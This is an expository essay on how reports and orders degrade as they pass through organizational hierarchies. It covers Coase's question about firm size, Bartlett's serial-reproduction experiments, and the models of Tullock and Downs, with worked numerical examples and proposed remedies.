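# How information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy: the models of Tullock, Downs and Williamson, and what they predict for AI-run organizations

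## The question before 1965: why can one person not run an organization of any size?

A hierarchy is an organization in which every member except the head answers to one superior. Reports travel up from the people who do the work to the person who decides, and orders travel down. In the 1960s three American economists, Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson, argued that reports and orders lose accuracy at every step, so that the head of a large organization knows less about it, and controls less of it, than the head of a small one. Their models apply to the size of firms and the workings of government agencies, and researchers have recently run related experiments on AI systems that report to one another. Before the three wrote, economists had been arguing since at least the 1920s about what stops a firm from growing.

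### Coase's question

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight complained that his colleagues often mentioned "diminishing returns to management" but hardly ever studied them (Canbäck, 1997, *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*). The phrase means that each additional piece of business under the same management yields less than the one before.

The question became practical in Britain, where a movement for "rationalization" wanted to merge the firms of struggling industries, such as Lancashire cotton, into larger and supposedly cheaper units. *Theories of the firm in England before Coase* (Cristiano, 2015) describes how economists at Cambridge and the London School of Economics resisted the claim that bigger firms are always more efficient. Frederick Lavington assumed in 1927 that organizing depends on limited human faculties, so the cost of coordination grows with the number of different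 processes a firm takes on. Austin Robinson, writing in 1931, saw no technical limit to a firm's efficiency but thought that management set one. Arnold Plant granted that a firm could speed up and widen its internal contacts, but doubted that the "(still only human) organism" at the centre could keep responding to more and more of them.

Philip Sargant Florence disagreed. He held that the managing unit was itself an organization, not bounded by any one person's capacity, so he saw no limit to the gains from larger scale. According to Canbäck, he argued that firms had not yet grown that far because managers had been slow to see how much they could control. Robinson replied in 1934 that the costs of coordination rise as firms grow. He also read the first official figures on the sizes of British firms as evidence that the best size was smaller than the largest possible one.

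In *The Nature of the Firm*, Plant's former student Ronald Coase (1937) posed the problem in the form that later economists took up. He described a firm as an area of the economy in which an employer's directions, rather than prices, decide who does what. He argued that firms exist because using the market has costs, since a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. But if an employer can save those costs by giving orders, Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?"

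Coase answered that the savings from organizing transactions inside a firm eventually run out. As a firm grows, the cost of organizing one more transaction may rise, and the entrepreneur may make more mistakes, putting people and materials to work where they are worth less than they would be elsewhere. Large firms may also have to pay more for what they use, for instance because people prefer the advantages of a small business. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Coase expected costs and mistakes to rise faster when a firm's business was spread over many places, when its activities were varied, and when prices were likely to change. He thought the telephone and the telegraph would tend to enlarge firms by making it cheaper to organize at a distance, but noted that a telephone that cut the cost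 of using the market even more would shrink them.

This explains where a firm stops, but much less about why the person at the centre makes more mistakes as the firm grows. Coase had tried the older explanation himself. In a 1932 letter, he agreed with a friend that decreasing returns to managerial ability seemed to set the limit. He later dropped that approach because, as Cristiano quotes him, it "was going nowhere".

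Limited attention is an incomplete explanation, as Florence had seen. A head who runs out of attention can hire managers and divide the work among them, so limited attention restricts how many people one person can supervise, but not the size of the whole organization. That size is limited only if dividing the work creates a problem of its own. Chester Barnard, drawing on his career as a corporate executive, came close to identifying this problem in 1938, when he held that the needs of communication keep working units small and restrict the executive organization above them in the same way. On Canbäck's reading, Herbert Simon argued in 1947 that information degrades as lines of communication lengthen. In *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price combine the two explanations, arguing that one manager's mental limits force a growing firm to add levels and that each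 level distorts the information passing through it.

### Layers, links and span

How many levels does a firm need? Call each level a layer, counting the head as one and the workers at the bottom as another. Call the step between two neighbouring layers a link, so that n layers have n − 1 links. The span of control, s, is the number of subordinates who report directly to one superior. If every superior has the same span, then N workers at the bottom require

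n = logₛ N + 1

layers, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set it out, and therefore logₛ N links. Where the result is not a whole number, the firm has to round up.

With a span of 10 subordinates per manager, a head can direct 10 workers over one link, 100 over two and 1,000 over three. A million workers, somewhat more than the 910,000 Walmart employed in 1998, need six links. The head and the workers are then separated by five layers containing 111,110 managers. Each tenfold growth in the workforce adds only one link.

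Whether those extra links matter depends on what happens at each of them. Let fidelity be the share of a message's content that survives one link. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give an example in which 90 percent of the top person's instructions reach the next layer intact, and 95 percent of those reach the layer below. The workers then receive 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of the original, a loss of 14.5 percent. If fidelity is the same at every link, the surviving share is simply that number multiplied by itself once per link. For a span of 10:

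| Workers | Links | Surviving at fidelity 0.99 | At 0.95 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

These fidelities are illustrative and were not measured in a real firm, but they show how much the loss depends on fidelity. At 0.99, a head could run a million workers with little more loss than a hundred, whereas at 0.90 an organization of a million would lose nearly half of every message on the way.

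The multiplication also assumes that each link damages the same proportion of what is still intact, and that no later link restores what an earlier one lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend both assumptions, arguing that it would be odd if an instruction the middle manager had garbled reached the worker in its correct form. The economists Marris and Mueller had taken the other side in 1980. How fast control declines depends a good deal on which side is right.

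An obvious remedy is to widen the span, since a million workers under a span of 100 need only three links. But a superior with a hundred subordinates has a tenth as much time for each as a superior with ten, and is likely to misunderstand more of what they report. Narrowing the span allows closer contact but adds links. With a span of 5, a million workers need nine links, because eight would reach only 390,625. At a fidelity of 0.90, the surviving share would drop from 0.53 with a span of 10 to 0.39. The narrower span would preserve more information only if the closer contact raised fidelity at each link above roughly 0.93. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a foundry and a law firm.

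### Noise, compression and self-interest

A single figure for fidelity doesn't show why information is lost. Suppose a foundry foreman finds cracks in 3 of 40 castings and tells his superior.

The superior may mishear and write down 13. This is noise, an error that nobody intends. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn divide passing on a message into four steps: formulating it, transmitting it, receiving it and remembering it. The receiver then formulates it again for the next listener. At any step, a person may omit, add or change something.

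The superior may instead have heard correctly but have to cover twenty foremen in a single page, and so write that quality has slipped a little, which is true but leaves out the number. This is compression, which means shortening a report so that the next reader can get through it. It follows from limited attention, which was the starting point for the economists of the 1930s. Williamson later argued that a head who was already fully occupied before the firm expanded has to give up detail about each part to know something about more parts. According to Canbäck, Kenneth Arrow made the related point in 1974 that organizations make communication easier by putting information into codes and standard categories, but lose some of it in doing so.

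Or the foreman, whose bonus depends on quality, may never mention the cracks. Filtering is choosing what to pass on and what to leave out. People sometimes filter to save space, which is a form of compression. Filtering out of self-interest is different, because the sender withholds something he knows the superior would want to hear about.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may not fix the others. A second foreman who inspects the same castings would probably expose a misheard number. But a second report would not help a superior who already has too much to read, and it would do little to counter silence if both foremen stood to lose the same bonus. Giving the superior more time to read would reduce the need to compress reports, but it would not change the foremen's motive to conceal information.

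Orders degrade in the same ways on the way down. A manager may misunderstand an instruction, shorten it for a larger number of subordinates, or carry out only the part that suits him. Control loss is the resulting gap between what those at the top intend and what those at the bottom do, caused by worse information going up and worse instructions coming down. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote Williamson, it occurs even where subordinates share their superior's aims completely, and all the more where they do not. If we treat a report passed up six links and the order that answers it as a single chain of twelve, a fidelity of 0.90 per link leaves 0.28 of the content. This calculation is crude, since an order is not a copy of a report and a sensible head may give a good order on a poor summary, but it shows why a firm could be in more trouble than the losses in either direction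 alone would suggest.

### Bartlett's chains

The best experimental evidence of unintended loss came from Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge. In 1920 and 1932 he published work on what he called serial reproduction. One person took in a descriptive or argumentative passage and reproduced it for a second, who reproduced that version for a third, and so on. Williamson brought these experiments into the economics of the firm in 1967, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reprint his summary.

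Names and numbers went first, and rarely survived more than a few reproductions intact. Descriptive words also turned into their opposites, events changed places, and opinions and conclusions were reversed, even in fairly short chains. Bartlett found the same with pictures. He had eighteen people redraw an owl, each copying the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was a recognizable cat.

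The participants were often well satisfied with their work, believing they had passed on everything important and at most dropped some minor details. This may be the most troubling result for an organization, because a manager who sincerely thinks a report is accurate will attach no warning to it, so the superior has no reason to look further.

Counting how much content survives can understate the damage, because content can also change into something else, as when the owl in Bartlett's chains became a cat. A superior who receives half a report may notice the gaps and ask about them, but one who receives a reversed conclusion will act on it.

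Roediger and colleagues reviewed the experiments that used Bartlett's method and concluded in 2014 that virtually all of them confirmed that errors become more likely as links are added. But managers in a firm can protect a message in ways that Bartlett's participants could not. They keep written records, can go back to the sender with a question, and usually know the subject. A ledger preserves the names and numbers that memory drops first. However, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's point that readers misinterpret even formal texts written to minimize misunderstanding. The experiments show that honest people garble messages in a chain when they have only the last version. They don't provide a rate of loss that could be used in the table above for a company with files and telephones, and they don't cover people with something to hide.

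In a lecture at the American Economic Association's annual meeting in December 1965, published in 1966, the economist Kenneth Boulding considered both honest error and the exercise of power. He said that almost all organizational structures tend to give the decision-maker false images, and that the larger and more authoritarian the organization, the more likely it was that those at the top were living in "purely imaginary worlds". He added that this was perhaps the most fundamental reason to expect returns to scale to diminish eventually. This answered Coase directly, but Boulding offered it as a remark, without a model of how the false images arise or how quickly they worsen as an organization grows.

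## Tullock, 1965: errors grow with the length of the chain

Gordon Tullock offered an explanation for those false images in *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, published in 1965, the year of Boulding's lecture. Tullock was a lawyer who had taken most of one economics course, and he knew hierarchies mainly from working in one. According to Rowley (2008), in *Gordon Tullock (1922‐ )*, he joined the US Foreign Service in 1947, served in China, Hong Kong and Korea, and ended in the State Department's Office of Intelligence and Research before resigning in 1956. His collaborator James Buchanan, quoted in Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, recalled that an "irritating personal narrative" of those years had almost obscured the analysis in the original manuscript.

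Tullock assumed that officials pursue their own advancement, as people in business do, whereas scholars of public administration then tended to regard senior officials as impartial servants of the public. Coyne (2008), in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, explains that Tullock built the book around one "reference politician", an ambitious official somewhere in the middle of a hierarchy who has to please his superiors and whose subordinates have to please him.

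### Whispering down the lane

Tullock begins with errors that arise even when no one in the chain is ambitious. In the children's game of telephone, or whispering down the lane, each player whispers to the next what he thinks he heard. Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, writing for Econlib, quote Tullock's claim that the amount of error "would increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. The game resembles Bartlett's chains, but Tullock applied it to both orders going down a government department and reports coming up.

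"Exponentially" is a strong word, and Tullock's support for it is the analogy with the game. If fidelity is the same at every link, it is accuracy that changes exponentially, by shrinking. At a fidelity of 0.90, the figures are:

| Links | Share still accurate | Share lost or wrong | Wrong content per unit of accurate content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
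| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.40 |

The share of the message that is wrong grows more and more slowly, because each link has less sound content left to damage, and it can never exceed 1. The ratio in the last column grows without limit, and almost exponentially once the chain is long. Tullock described error as "noise" in the sense of communications theory, where engineers compare noise with signal, so he may have had something like this ratio in mind. Error itself would grow exponentially only if mistakes caused further mistakes, for instance if a wrong figure led one official to a wrong conclusion, which led the next to a wrong recommendation. That can happen for a few links, but nothing in the game implies that it usually does.

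Tullock's claim about complexity is easier to defend. Suppose each part of a message has a 99 percent chance of surviving each link. A single fact then has a 96 percent chance of surviving four links, but a plan with ten parts has only a 67 percent chance of arriving intact, since 0.99 to the fortieth power is 0.67. Doubling the number of parts lowers that chance exactly as much as doubling the number of links. Each part still has a 96 percent chance of surviving, so complexity matters most when one wrong detail ruins the whole plan, as when a convoy has the right route but the wrong day.

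Large organizations can survive a loss of information that is exponential in the length of the chain, because the chain lengthens far more slowly than the workforce grows. If errors in relaying messages were the only problem, a large department would be worse informed than a small one, but not hopelessly so.

### Why officials send up what is welcome

An official whose promotion depends on pleasing his superior does better to pass on what the superior hopes to hear than the truth. Tullock raised this objection to the usual defence of a hierarchy, which is that it improves information on the way up. In that defence, each rank passes on only the most important facts it receives, until the president reads two pages distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of people. This assumes that each official wants to pass on the best summary of the truth. Murray Rothbard, a free-market economist,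 restated Tullock's objection in an essay that appears on Mises Wire as *Why the Bureaucracy Keeps Getting Bigger*.

Rothbard's example is an envoy who reports that the president's policy in Croatia is failing. While the outcome is still in doubt, the president decides the envoy is a troublemaker and promotes the colleagues who say that all is well. If the policy later collapses, the president still thinks of the envoy that way, and he can excuse the colleagues because nearly everyone made the same mistake. Over time, the people who best filter reports to please their superiors rise to the ranks where that filtering has the most effect.

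Even a mild bias toward good news compounds as reports pass up the chain. Suppose 1,000 reports, half of them bad news, go through four links, and the officials at each link pass on 95 percent of the good news and 80 percent of the bad. At these invented rates, the top receives about 407 good reports and 205 bad ones, so the share of bad news falls from a half to a third. Every report that arrives is true, so a head who checked them against the facts would find no errors.

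The argument assumes that a superior can't tell a flattering report from an accurate one until it's too late. According to Haeffele and Hobson, Tullock expected this in government because a firm can eventually compare its managers' reports with its profits, while a government office has no such measure, so its supervisors fall back on seniority, popularity and flattery. Tullock drew his evidence largely from the Foreign Service. In his later book, quoted at length in *Long Review*, he remembered a colleague who rose much faster than he did. The man kept talking about improving his bridge game because he had heard that the ambassador liked bridge, and Tullock could not get him to discuss the politics of the country where he was serving.

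Stories like this make the mechanism believable, but they can't show how common it is. In *Gordon Tullock and the Rational Choice Commitment*, a discussion led by Boettke (2017), Michael Munger recalls that James Anderson, reviewing the book in 1966, treated the idea of a self-seeking official as almost enough to discredit it. That objection now looks weak. A better one is that Tullock gave everyone the same motive, whereas Anthony Downs would soon distinguish several types of official. Peirce (1981), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Labor Market*, accepted that Tullock's ambitious official will write reports he does not believe if his career requires it, but pointed out that people differ in how far they resist, and that much depends on what they would lose by being honest.

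### The tasks that are too large to coordinate

After the chapter on whispering, Tullock spent two chapters on what he called a mental experiment. He opened the next chapter by concluding that the people at the top would need talent "hundreds of times as great" as that of the lowest ranks to process all the relevant information (quoted in Coyne).

Tullock's reasoning can be reconstructed with simple numbers that are not his own. Suppose every superior has five subordinates and the chain has four links, so that 625 people at the bottom collect information. For nothing to be lost, each superior just above them would have to absorb what five people found out, each one in the next layer what 25 found out, then 125, and the head 625. The head would therefore need 625 times the capacity of a junior official. If the head is no abler than anyone else, every layer has to discard four fifths of what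 it receives, and one part in 625 reaches the top. A head with twice the ability would raise that to two parts in 625.

This loss is far more severe than the loss from whispering. At a fidelity of 0.90, 66 percent of a message survives four links, but the same four links have room for less than 0.2 percent of what people at the bottom know. This loss would explain why, in Tullock's words, high officials "frequently demonstrate publicly the most egregious ignorance" of the areas they supervise, even if they aren't stupid and no one has lied to them.

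How much is lost in summarizing depends on the information. A head who needs only total sales loses nothing when 625 figures are added into one, but opinion in 625 villages can't be added up this way. The talent argument therefore holds for work where the central decision depends on local details that are hard to summarize. Foreign policy, which Tullock knew best, is probably close to the worst case.

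Tullock concluded from this that when a job needs many people working in close coordination, a hierarchy large enough to do it may be unable to coordinate them. Suppose a task takes 10,000 workers and fails unless 80 percent of the head's instructions reach them intact. With a span of 10 and a fidelity of 0.90, only 66 percent do. In a hierarchy of 100 workers, 81 percent would, but 100 workers are too few for the job. No size of hierarchy could do this task, and a government that assigned it anyway would see it fail, perhaps even with better staff.

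The remaining option is to ask for less, which is the subject of Tullock's next chapter, "Relaxing Requirements". Haeffele and Hobson list four ways he saw to cope with weak supervision. An organization can keep to fields where supervision is easy, give its members routine work, inspect some of their work at random and without warning, or accept that subordinates will partly go their own way. Random inspection is the most interesting because the superior sees the work itself rather than a report about it, and subordinates have a reason to do all of it properly when they can't predict what he will check.

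Tullock also wanted to move decisions closer to the people with the information, which shortens the chain and simplifies the messages. Coyne points out that local decision-makers may then pursue their own aims. Rowley writes that senior officials lose control if they delegate and decide in ignorance if they don't. Tullock called this loss of control "bureaucratic free enterprise". In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the political scientist Vincent Ostrom used the term to describe how groups inside a very large agency set their own missions and collect side payments, including bribes.

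Tullock preferred to leave coordination to the market where he could. He asked why the US Army struggled to supply spare parts for a largely standardized fleet when American motorists easily got parts for cars of every make. The comparison doesn't isolate the loss of information. A parts dealer can see from prices what is scarce, and he earns money by having the part in stock, so the army's trouble could come from poor messages, weak incentives, or the conditions in which armies operate.

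### What changed in 1992

Tullock returned to the subject in *Economic Hierarchies, Organization and the Structure of Production*. He drew on the newer economics of the firm and, according to the publisher's description of *Bureaucracy* (Tullock, 2005), compared corporations with government bureaus. He found much the same behaviour in both, although he thought corporations more efficient. *Economic Hierarchies* also contains an explicit model with a rate of loss.

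The model, which *Long Review* quotes, has a society of 40 people who each perform 10 acts a day. One of them becomes dictator. He supervises three people, who each supervise three more, who each supervise another three, which puts 27 people at the bottom. Only those 27 still act on the outside world, so the number of acts falls from 400 to 270. The dictator loses a quarter of his remaining control at each stage. After three stages, 42 percent of the acts at the bottom follow his wishes, or about 114 of the 270, compared with the 10 he controlled before he became dictator.

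If the dictator drops the lowest rank and directs nine workers through three supervisors, 56 percent of their acts follow his wishes, but that is only about 50 acts out of 90. Tullock thought a dictator might still choose the smaller hierarchy if those 50 acts mattered more to him than the rest. He believed that most dictators, and supermarket branch managers too, do something similar. They handle the most important matters themselves, pass others through a small, closely watched staff, and leave the rest to a wide hierarchy that they barely control.

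Adding layers lets the top get more done, even though it controls the bottom less accurately. Each new layer triples the number of workers and multiplies the share under control by 0.75, so the number of obedient acts rises by a factor of 2.25. That number would keep rising as long as more than a third of the control survived each stage. Loss of control alone therefore doesn't limit an organization's size in Tullock's model.

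It does so only because misdirected acts do no harm. The reviewer objects that Tullock treats the other 156 acts as irrelevant to the dictator's wishes, when some would be sabotage and others well-meant mistakes. If a misdirected act harms the dictator as much as an obedient one helps him, the large hierarchy leaves him worse off by the equivalent of 42 obedient acts, and the small one leaves him better off by 11. The small hierarchy serves him better whenever a misdirected act does more than about 54 percent as much harm as an obedient act does good. The harm may be well above that level in an army or a hospital, but may not be in a chain of shops.

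In 1992 Tullock also defended the office informer, who tells the boss what the staff would rather hide, because she gives him a source outside the chain of reports. He valued accounts for a similar reason, although he thought a manager who relied on them alone would do worse than one who also considered how much competition each division faced. He repeated his advice about relaxing requirements more plainly, saying that nobody should set up an organization that needs perfect coordination to succeed. But he could not say which structure suits which task, and wrote that the basic structure "remains a puzzle."

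### Experts inside the bureaucracy

*Experts Whispering Down the Lane*, a recent working paper, extends the whispering argument to specialists. A scholar of public choice, the economic study of decisions made outside markets, summarized it for Econlib in 2026. A patient hears a doctor's opinion directly, but a vice president of marketing who wants advice on a new product asks a manager, who asks a team, and the vice president receives a summary of a summary of the team's opinion. The author calls the information lost along the way "information leakage", to match the "authority leakage" that Downs described in orders going down the hierarchy.

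Expert opinions are especially vulnerable to it. A technical term may confuse the manager who has to repeat it, but a plain translation is less exact. Metaphors are riskier still. The author once described a violent snowstorm to students in Louisiana as a "hurricane with snow", which conveyed how serious it was, but someone further down a chain might take the phrase literally. Such a misunderstanding is also hard for the vice president to clear up, because the question has to go back through the same layers.

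Organizations put up with these errors because a large staff can find out more than one person could. As the staff grows, it gathers more information but transmits it less reliably. Tullock concludes that there must be a best size, but doesn't say what it is.

That conclusion also assumes that additional experts mostly rediscover what their colleagues already know. If ten times the staff gathered ten times the information and the extra link destroyed a tenth of it, nine times as much would reach the top, and a larger staff would always be better. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in staff adds only the same amount of new information. At Tullock's loss of 25 percent per link, with a span of 10, the amount reaching the top is greatest with a staff of between 1,000 and 10,000. At a loss of 10 percent, the best size is at least a billion people, which is effectively no limit. Both figures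 assume that the experts and their managers are trying to tell the truth.

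## Downs, 1964–1967: officials filter what they send upward

Anthony Downs, an American economist who advised the RAND Corporation, a research institute, replaced Tullock's single ambitious official with five types, each with his own reasons for distorting reports. He first published the theory in a short paper, *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). He had only 3,300 words to summarize a manuscript of about 180,000, so he listed his main hypotheses with almost none of the reasoning. He then wrote a 150-page RAND memorandum, *Bureaucratic structure and decision-making* (1966), and the full book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), which he intended as a theory that could predict at least some of what bureaus do.

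### What counts as a bureau

Downs called an organization a bureau if it has four characteristics. It is large enough that its highest-ranking members personally know less than half of all the members. Most of its members work full time and depend on the job for most of their income. It hires, promotes and keeps people, at least in theory, based on how well they do their jobs, rather than on their birth or on election by voters. No outside market puts a value on most of what it produces. Apart from its elected Pope, the Catholic Church is a bureau, and so are the Chinese Communist army and the University of California. General Motors is not, although the public relations department of its Chevrolet division can be one.

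All four characteristics make it harder for the head to learn the truth. In a large bureau, he doesn't know most of the people who write the reports, so he can't judge the reports by who wrote them. Members who depend on their salary, and on their superiors for promotion, have a lot to lose by sending unwelcome news. As Tullock had pointed out, a bureau also has no profit figure to check a flattering report against. Downs applied the last characteristic to individuals as well, so an employee of a retailer such as Sears, Roebuck counts as a bureaucrat if no market can value his own output. The theory therefore covers much of a company's headquarters as well as government.

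Downs also assumed that information takes time, effort or money to obtain, that people can absorb only a limited amount of it, and that some uncertainty always remains. This uncertainty lets officials distort their reports. Being too hopeful about whether a program will work is much safer than misstating the number of trucks in a garage, which anyone can count.

### Five types of official

Downs sorted officials into five types by their goals. Climbers and conservers care only about themselves, while the other three types combine self-interest with loyalty to something larger. The slant shown in the last column follows from each type's goals.

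| Type | Main goal | Likely slant in reports |
|---|---|---|
| Climber | More power, income and prestige | Exaggerates his successes and the importance of his office |
| Conserver | Keeping his present position and convenience | Plays down problems and ideas that might bring change |
| Zealot | A narrow policy, and the power to carry it out | Picks evidence that favors the policy |
| Advocate | A broader set of policies or a whole organization | Fair about proposals inside it, partisan toward outsiders |
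| Statesman | The good of society, and influence over important policies | Leans toward his own idea of the public interest |

Suppose an army's new radio fails in the rain during a test. A climber who sponsored the radio reports that it worked on most days. A conserver reports that the old radios are adequate, and a zealot for the new one describes the failures as early faults that can be fixed. An advocate tells the army's chief that the radio fails, but tells the defense minister that the army needs more money for radios. Only the statesman reports the failure to everyone, though he may also argue for spending the money on something else.

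An official's type can change. Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists three influences on it: temperament, the pressures of the post, and the official's chances of getting what he wants. A climber with no prospect of further promotion, for instance, has good reason to become a conserver. According to the notes, natural statesmen are misfits in office, and most end up behaving like advocates because their posts require it. If so, replacing a partisan department head with an impartial one may barely change the reports.

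The types are easier to apply after the event than before it, because almost any slanted report fits one of them. An analyst can use them to predict how an official will slant a report only by identifying the official's type before reading it, for example from the official's career prospects.

### Why the errors accumulate

Downs thought that officials inevitably distort the information they relay, and that under many common conditions the distortions become "cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels rises. They accumulate when officials distort information in the same direction. If six officials in a row each raise a figure by 10 percent, it ends up 77 percent too high, but if three raise it by 10 percent and three lower it by 10 percent, it ends up only 3 percent too low. Officials in the same chain often distort in the same direction because they share a program and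 a budget, and each has to satisfy someone who wants that program to succeed.

Downs wrote that the head may then receive a picture that is too optimistic and reflects his own preconceptions and policy wishes. The optimism doesn't follow from the five types of official alone, because a climber or an advocate who wants a larger budget has reason to exaggerate the danger his bureau exists to meet. For example, a naval staff could report both that its ships are in excellent condition and that the enemy has twice as many. The head would then be too confident about his own organization's performance and too worried about the world outside it.

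More generally, leaders can hear their own views reflected back because subordinates slant reports to please them. *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators* (Webb, 1969), written for the US Defense Department's research agency, reviewed how organizations misread evidence. Webb put "distortion to please receiver" first among the biases that organizations create. He argued that it does the most damage when the subordinate guesses wrong and slants the report toward something the superior never wanted. So a leader who sincerely wants the facts can still be told what his staff think he believes. Webb illustrated this mostly with anecdotes from politics, which make it plausible but don't show how often it happens.

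### Screening

Officials also have to leave things out. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) reproduces two of the book's propositions about this. The longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from in a given period. When many officials each condense information before passing it on, the final version differs greatly in quality from the original.

Suppose that half of the information is lost at each link. After six links, 1/64 is left, or about 1.6 percent. In a very large organization, even that would be far too much for anyone to read. With a span of 10, six links connect the head to a million people, and 1/64 of what they know is as much as 15,625 of them know. The officials in between would therefore have to discard much more than half at each link.

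What the head loses depends on how officials choose what to pass on. If they chose at random, a particular warning from the bottom would have one chance in 64 of reaching him. If each official had a 90 percent chance of recognizing the warning as important and keeping it, the chance would be 53 percent, even though they still discarded half of everything else. But because every official has to omit much of what he receives, one who drops an item to protect himself can always say he had no room for it, and his superior will find it hard to prove otherwise.

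### Authority leakage and the laws of control

Officials shorten reports as they pass them up and add detail to orders as they pass them down. If a minister orders faster decisions on building permits, the next official down decides which permits, and the one below decides which checks to skip. Downs argued that officials choose these details to suit themselves, their section or a policy they hold sacred. He called the resulting loss authority leakage, a term Econlib traces to his 1966 memorandum.

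Downs warned that in a hierarchy with many levels, most of what the lowest ranks do may be "completely unrelated to the goals of top-level officials". If "most" means more than half, then over six links each official would have to carry out less than about 89 percent of what his superior wants. Over three links, the figure would have to be below 79 percent. Officials who follow 95 percent of their orders would not produce that much leakage in an organization of realistic size.

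Downs also concluded that the people at the top know much of what their organization does makes no sense in terms of its formal goals, so they fear thorough investigations by outsiders and go to great lengths to avoid attracting them. They value personal loyalty in their immediate subordinates because they need people who will keep embarrassing matters quiet. Staff chosen for their discretion may also keep such matters from the leader.

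In the book, Downs stated the limits of control as laws. Under the Law of Imperfect Control, no one can fully control the behavior of a large organization. Under the Law of Diminishing Control, the larger an organization becomes, the less control those at the top have over its actions. Under the Law of Decreasing Coordination, the larger an organization becomes, the less well its actions are coordinated.

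The Law of Imperfect Control is close to a truism. Downs's Law of Diminishing Control is more substantive, but he did not specify how quickly control declines as an organization grows. The chain of command lengthens much more slowly than the workforce grows, so control could decline very gradually, and the head may still get more done, as Tullock's dictator did. The law therefore can't be used to determine the size at which an organization should stop growing.

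### Four remedies and what they cost

Downs thought leaders could counter this filtering. In the 1964 paper, he recommends redundant channels and ways of bypassing intermediate levels, which look inefficient but let leaders check how much the official channel distorts information. In the book, he adds counterbiases and distortion-proof messages.

**Redundant channels** give the head the same information from more than one source. A second source adds salaries and reading time, and since the head's time is limited, each source has to be briefer. Redundancy fails when the sources are not independent, as when two foremen stand to lose the same bonus. Even honest sources may agree before they report, which Webb called "pseudo-confirmation". In his example, several agencies in an American embassy work as a "country team" and send home a single agreed interpretation. The reader in Washington can't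 tell whether five people reached the same conclusion separately or four gave way to the fifth. Webb wanted dissenters to be able to add a footnote, but he noticed that people stay quiet on small matters so that colleagues will listen on large ones. Other researchers studied mathematically how much protection a second channel offers in theory.

**Counterbiases** are the corrections a superior makes for a slant he knows about. If a department always asks for 20 percent more than it needs, he divides its request by 1.2. This takes very little effort, and many superiors have held their subordinates' jobs and remember what they used to exaggerate. But an honest department that asks for the 100 it needs will now get 83, and will learn to ask for 120. If two superiors in the same chain both make the correction, they will cut even an inflated request of 120 to 83. Discounting also cannot restore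 a fact that someone left out, and a superior can misuse it to dismiss news he dislikes. Webb imagined a harassed official dismissing a report of a troublesome new movement in a calm region with "Joe is always spooked by shadows under the bed".

In a **bypass**, the superior skips the intermediate layers and goes directly to the source. Webb retold a story about the physicist Niels Bohr, who visited the wartime atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and discussed a new idea with the 25-year-old Richard Feynman before taking it to the senior scientists. Bohr chose Feynman because he remembered him as someone who argued without caring about Bohr's reputation. Bohr knew the physics, so he could judge Feynman's objections himself. A minister who visits a tax office may not understand what he sees, and after the first visit the staff will prepare for the next. Bypass also gives the superior more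 to read. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote in a passage quoted by Webb that unofficial sources, on top of the official papers, leave a president "subject to drowning in paper". Another of Downs's laws suggests why this could get worse, since requests for a free service rise until they exhaust the provider's capacity. If anyone can write to the head of an organization, people will probably write until he can't read any more.

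**Distortion-proof messages** have a form that intermediate officials can't easily change, such as a count based on a fixed definition and passed up unchanged. In the foundry, every foreman would report the number of cracked castings, and nobody on the way up could turn 3 out of 40 into "quality has slipped a little". But a fixed form has no place for problems its designers didn't foresee. If nobody may condense the reports, the head also has to read all of them or have a machine add them up. The method doesn't prevent distortion by the person who writes the message. A foreman whose bonus depends on the count can call a short crack a scratch. Readers can also reinterpret a number that arrives intact. In Webb's example, an analyst treats tax receipts as a measure of economic development until they disappoint him, then decides that they really measure people's confidence in their government.

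Leaders who find all this inadequate often create a separate body to watch the first one. Downs stated this as his Fourth Law in 1964: "Any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another." His examples were the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office, which oversaw the spending of other US agencies. With one inspector for every 20 officials, an agency of 100,000 needs 5,000 inspectors. If each supervisor oversees 10 people, an inspector's report passes through four links to reach the top, so it can lose information in the same way as the reports the inspectors are meant to check.

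The series of inspectorates would soon end, because at the same ratio 250 people would inspect the inspectors and about 13 would inspect those 250. Resistance from the people under inspection is harder to avoid. Under the Law of Counter Control, also from the book, the more effort those at the top put into controlling subordinates, the more effort the subordinates put into evading it.

Webb's report reprints a different proposal, from the political scientist Davis Bobrow, to remove the motive for distortion. He would assign reporting to people whose careers don't depend on the superior they inform, and to organizations that don't run the programs they assess. This should reduce flattery, but these people may know less about the work than those who do it, and paying them creates another organization of the kind Downs described.

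### Would loyal officials do any better?

Downs expected a bureau to run more easily and cheaply if its members shared the same goals. Bureaus therefore recruit people who already share their goals and teach an ideology to the rest. He thought deeper indoctrination was so difficult that many bureaus avoid tasks that would require it.

Officials would still screen information, because time is limited. The Law of Imperfect Control would also still hold, since no one could know everything that a large organization does. Downs blamed officials' biases for policies that are too simple and take too little account of uncertainty, especially when time is short. Loyal officials would cause some of this too, because qualifications are among the easiest things to cut when a report has to fit on one page.

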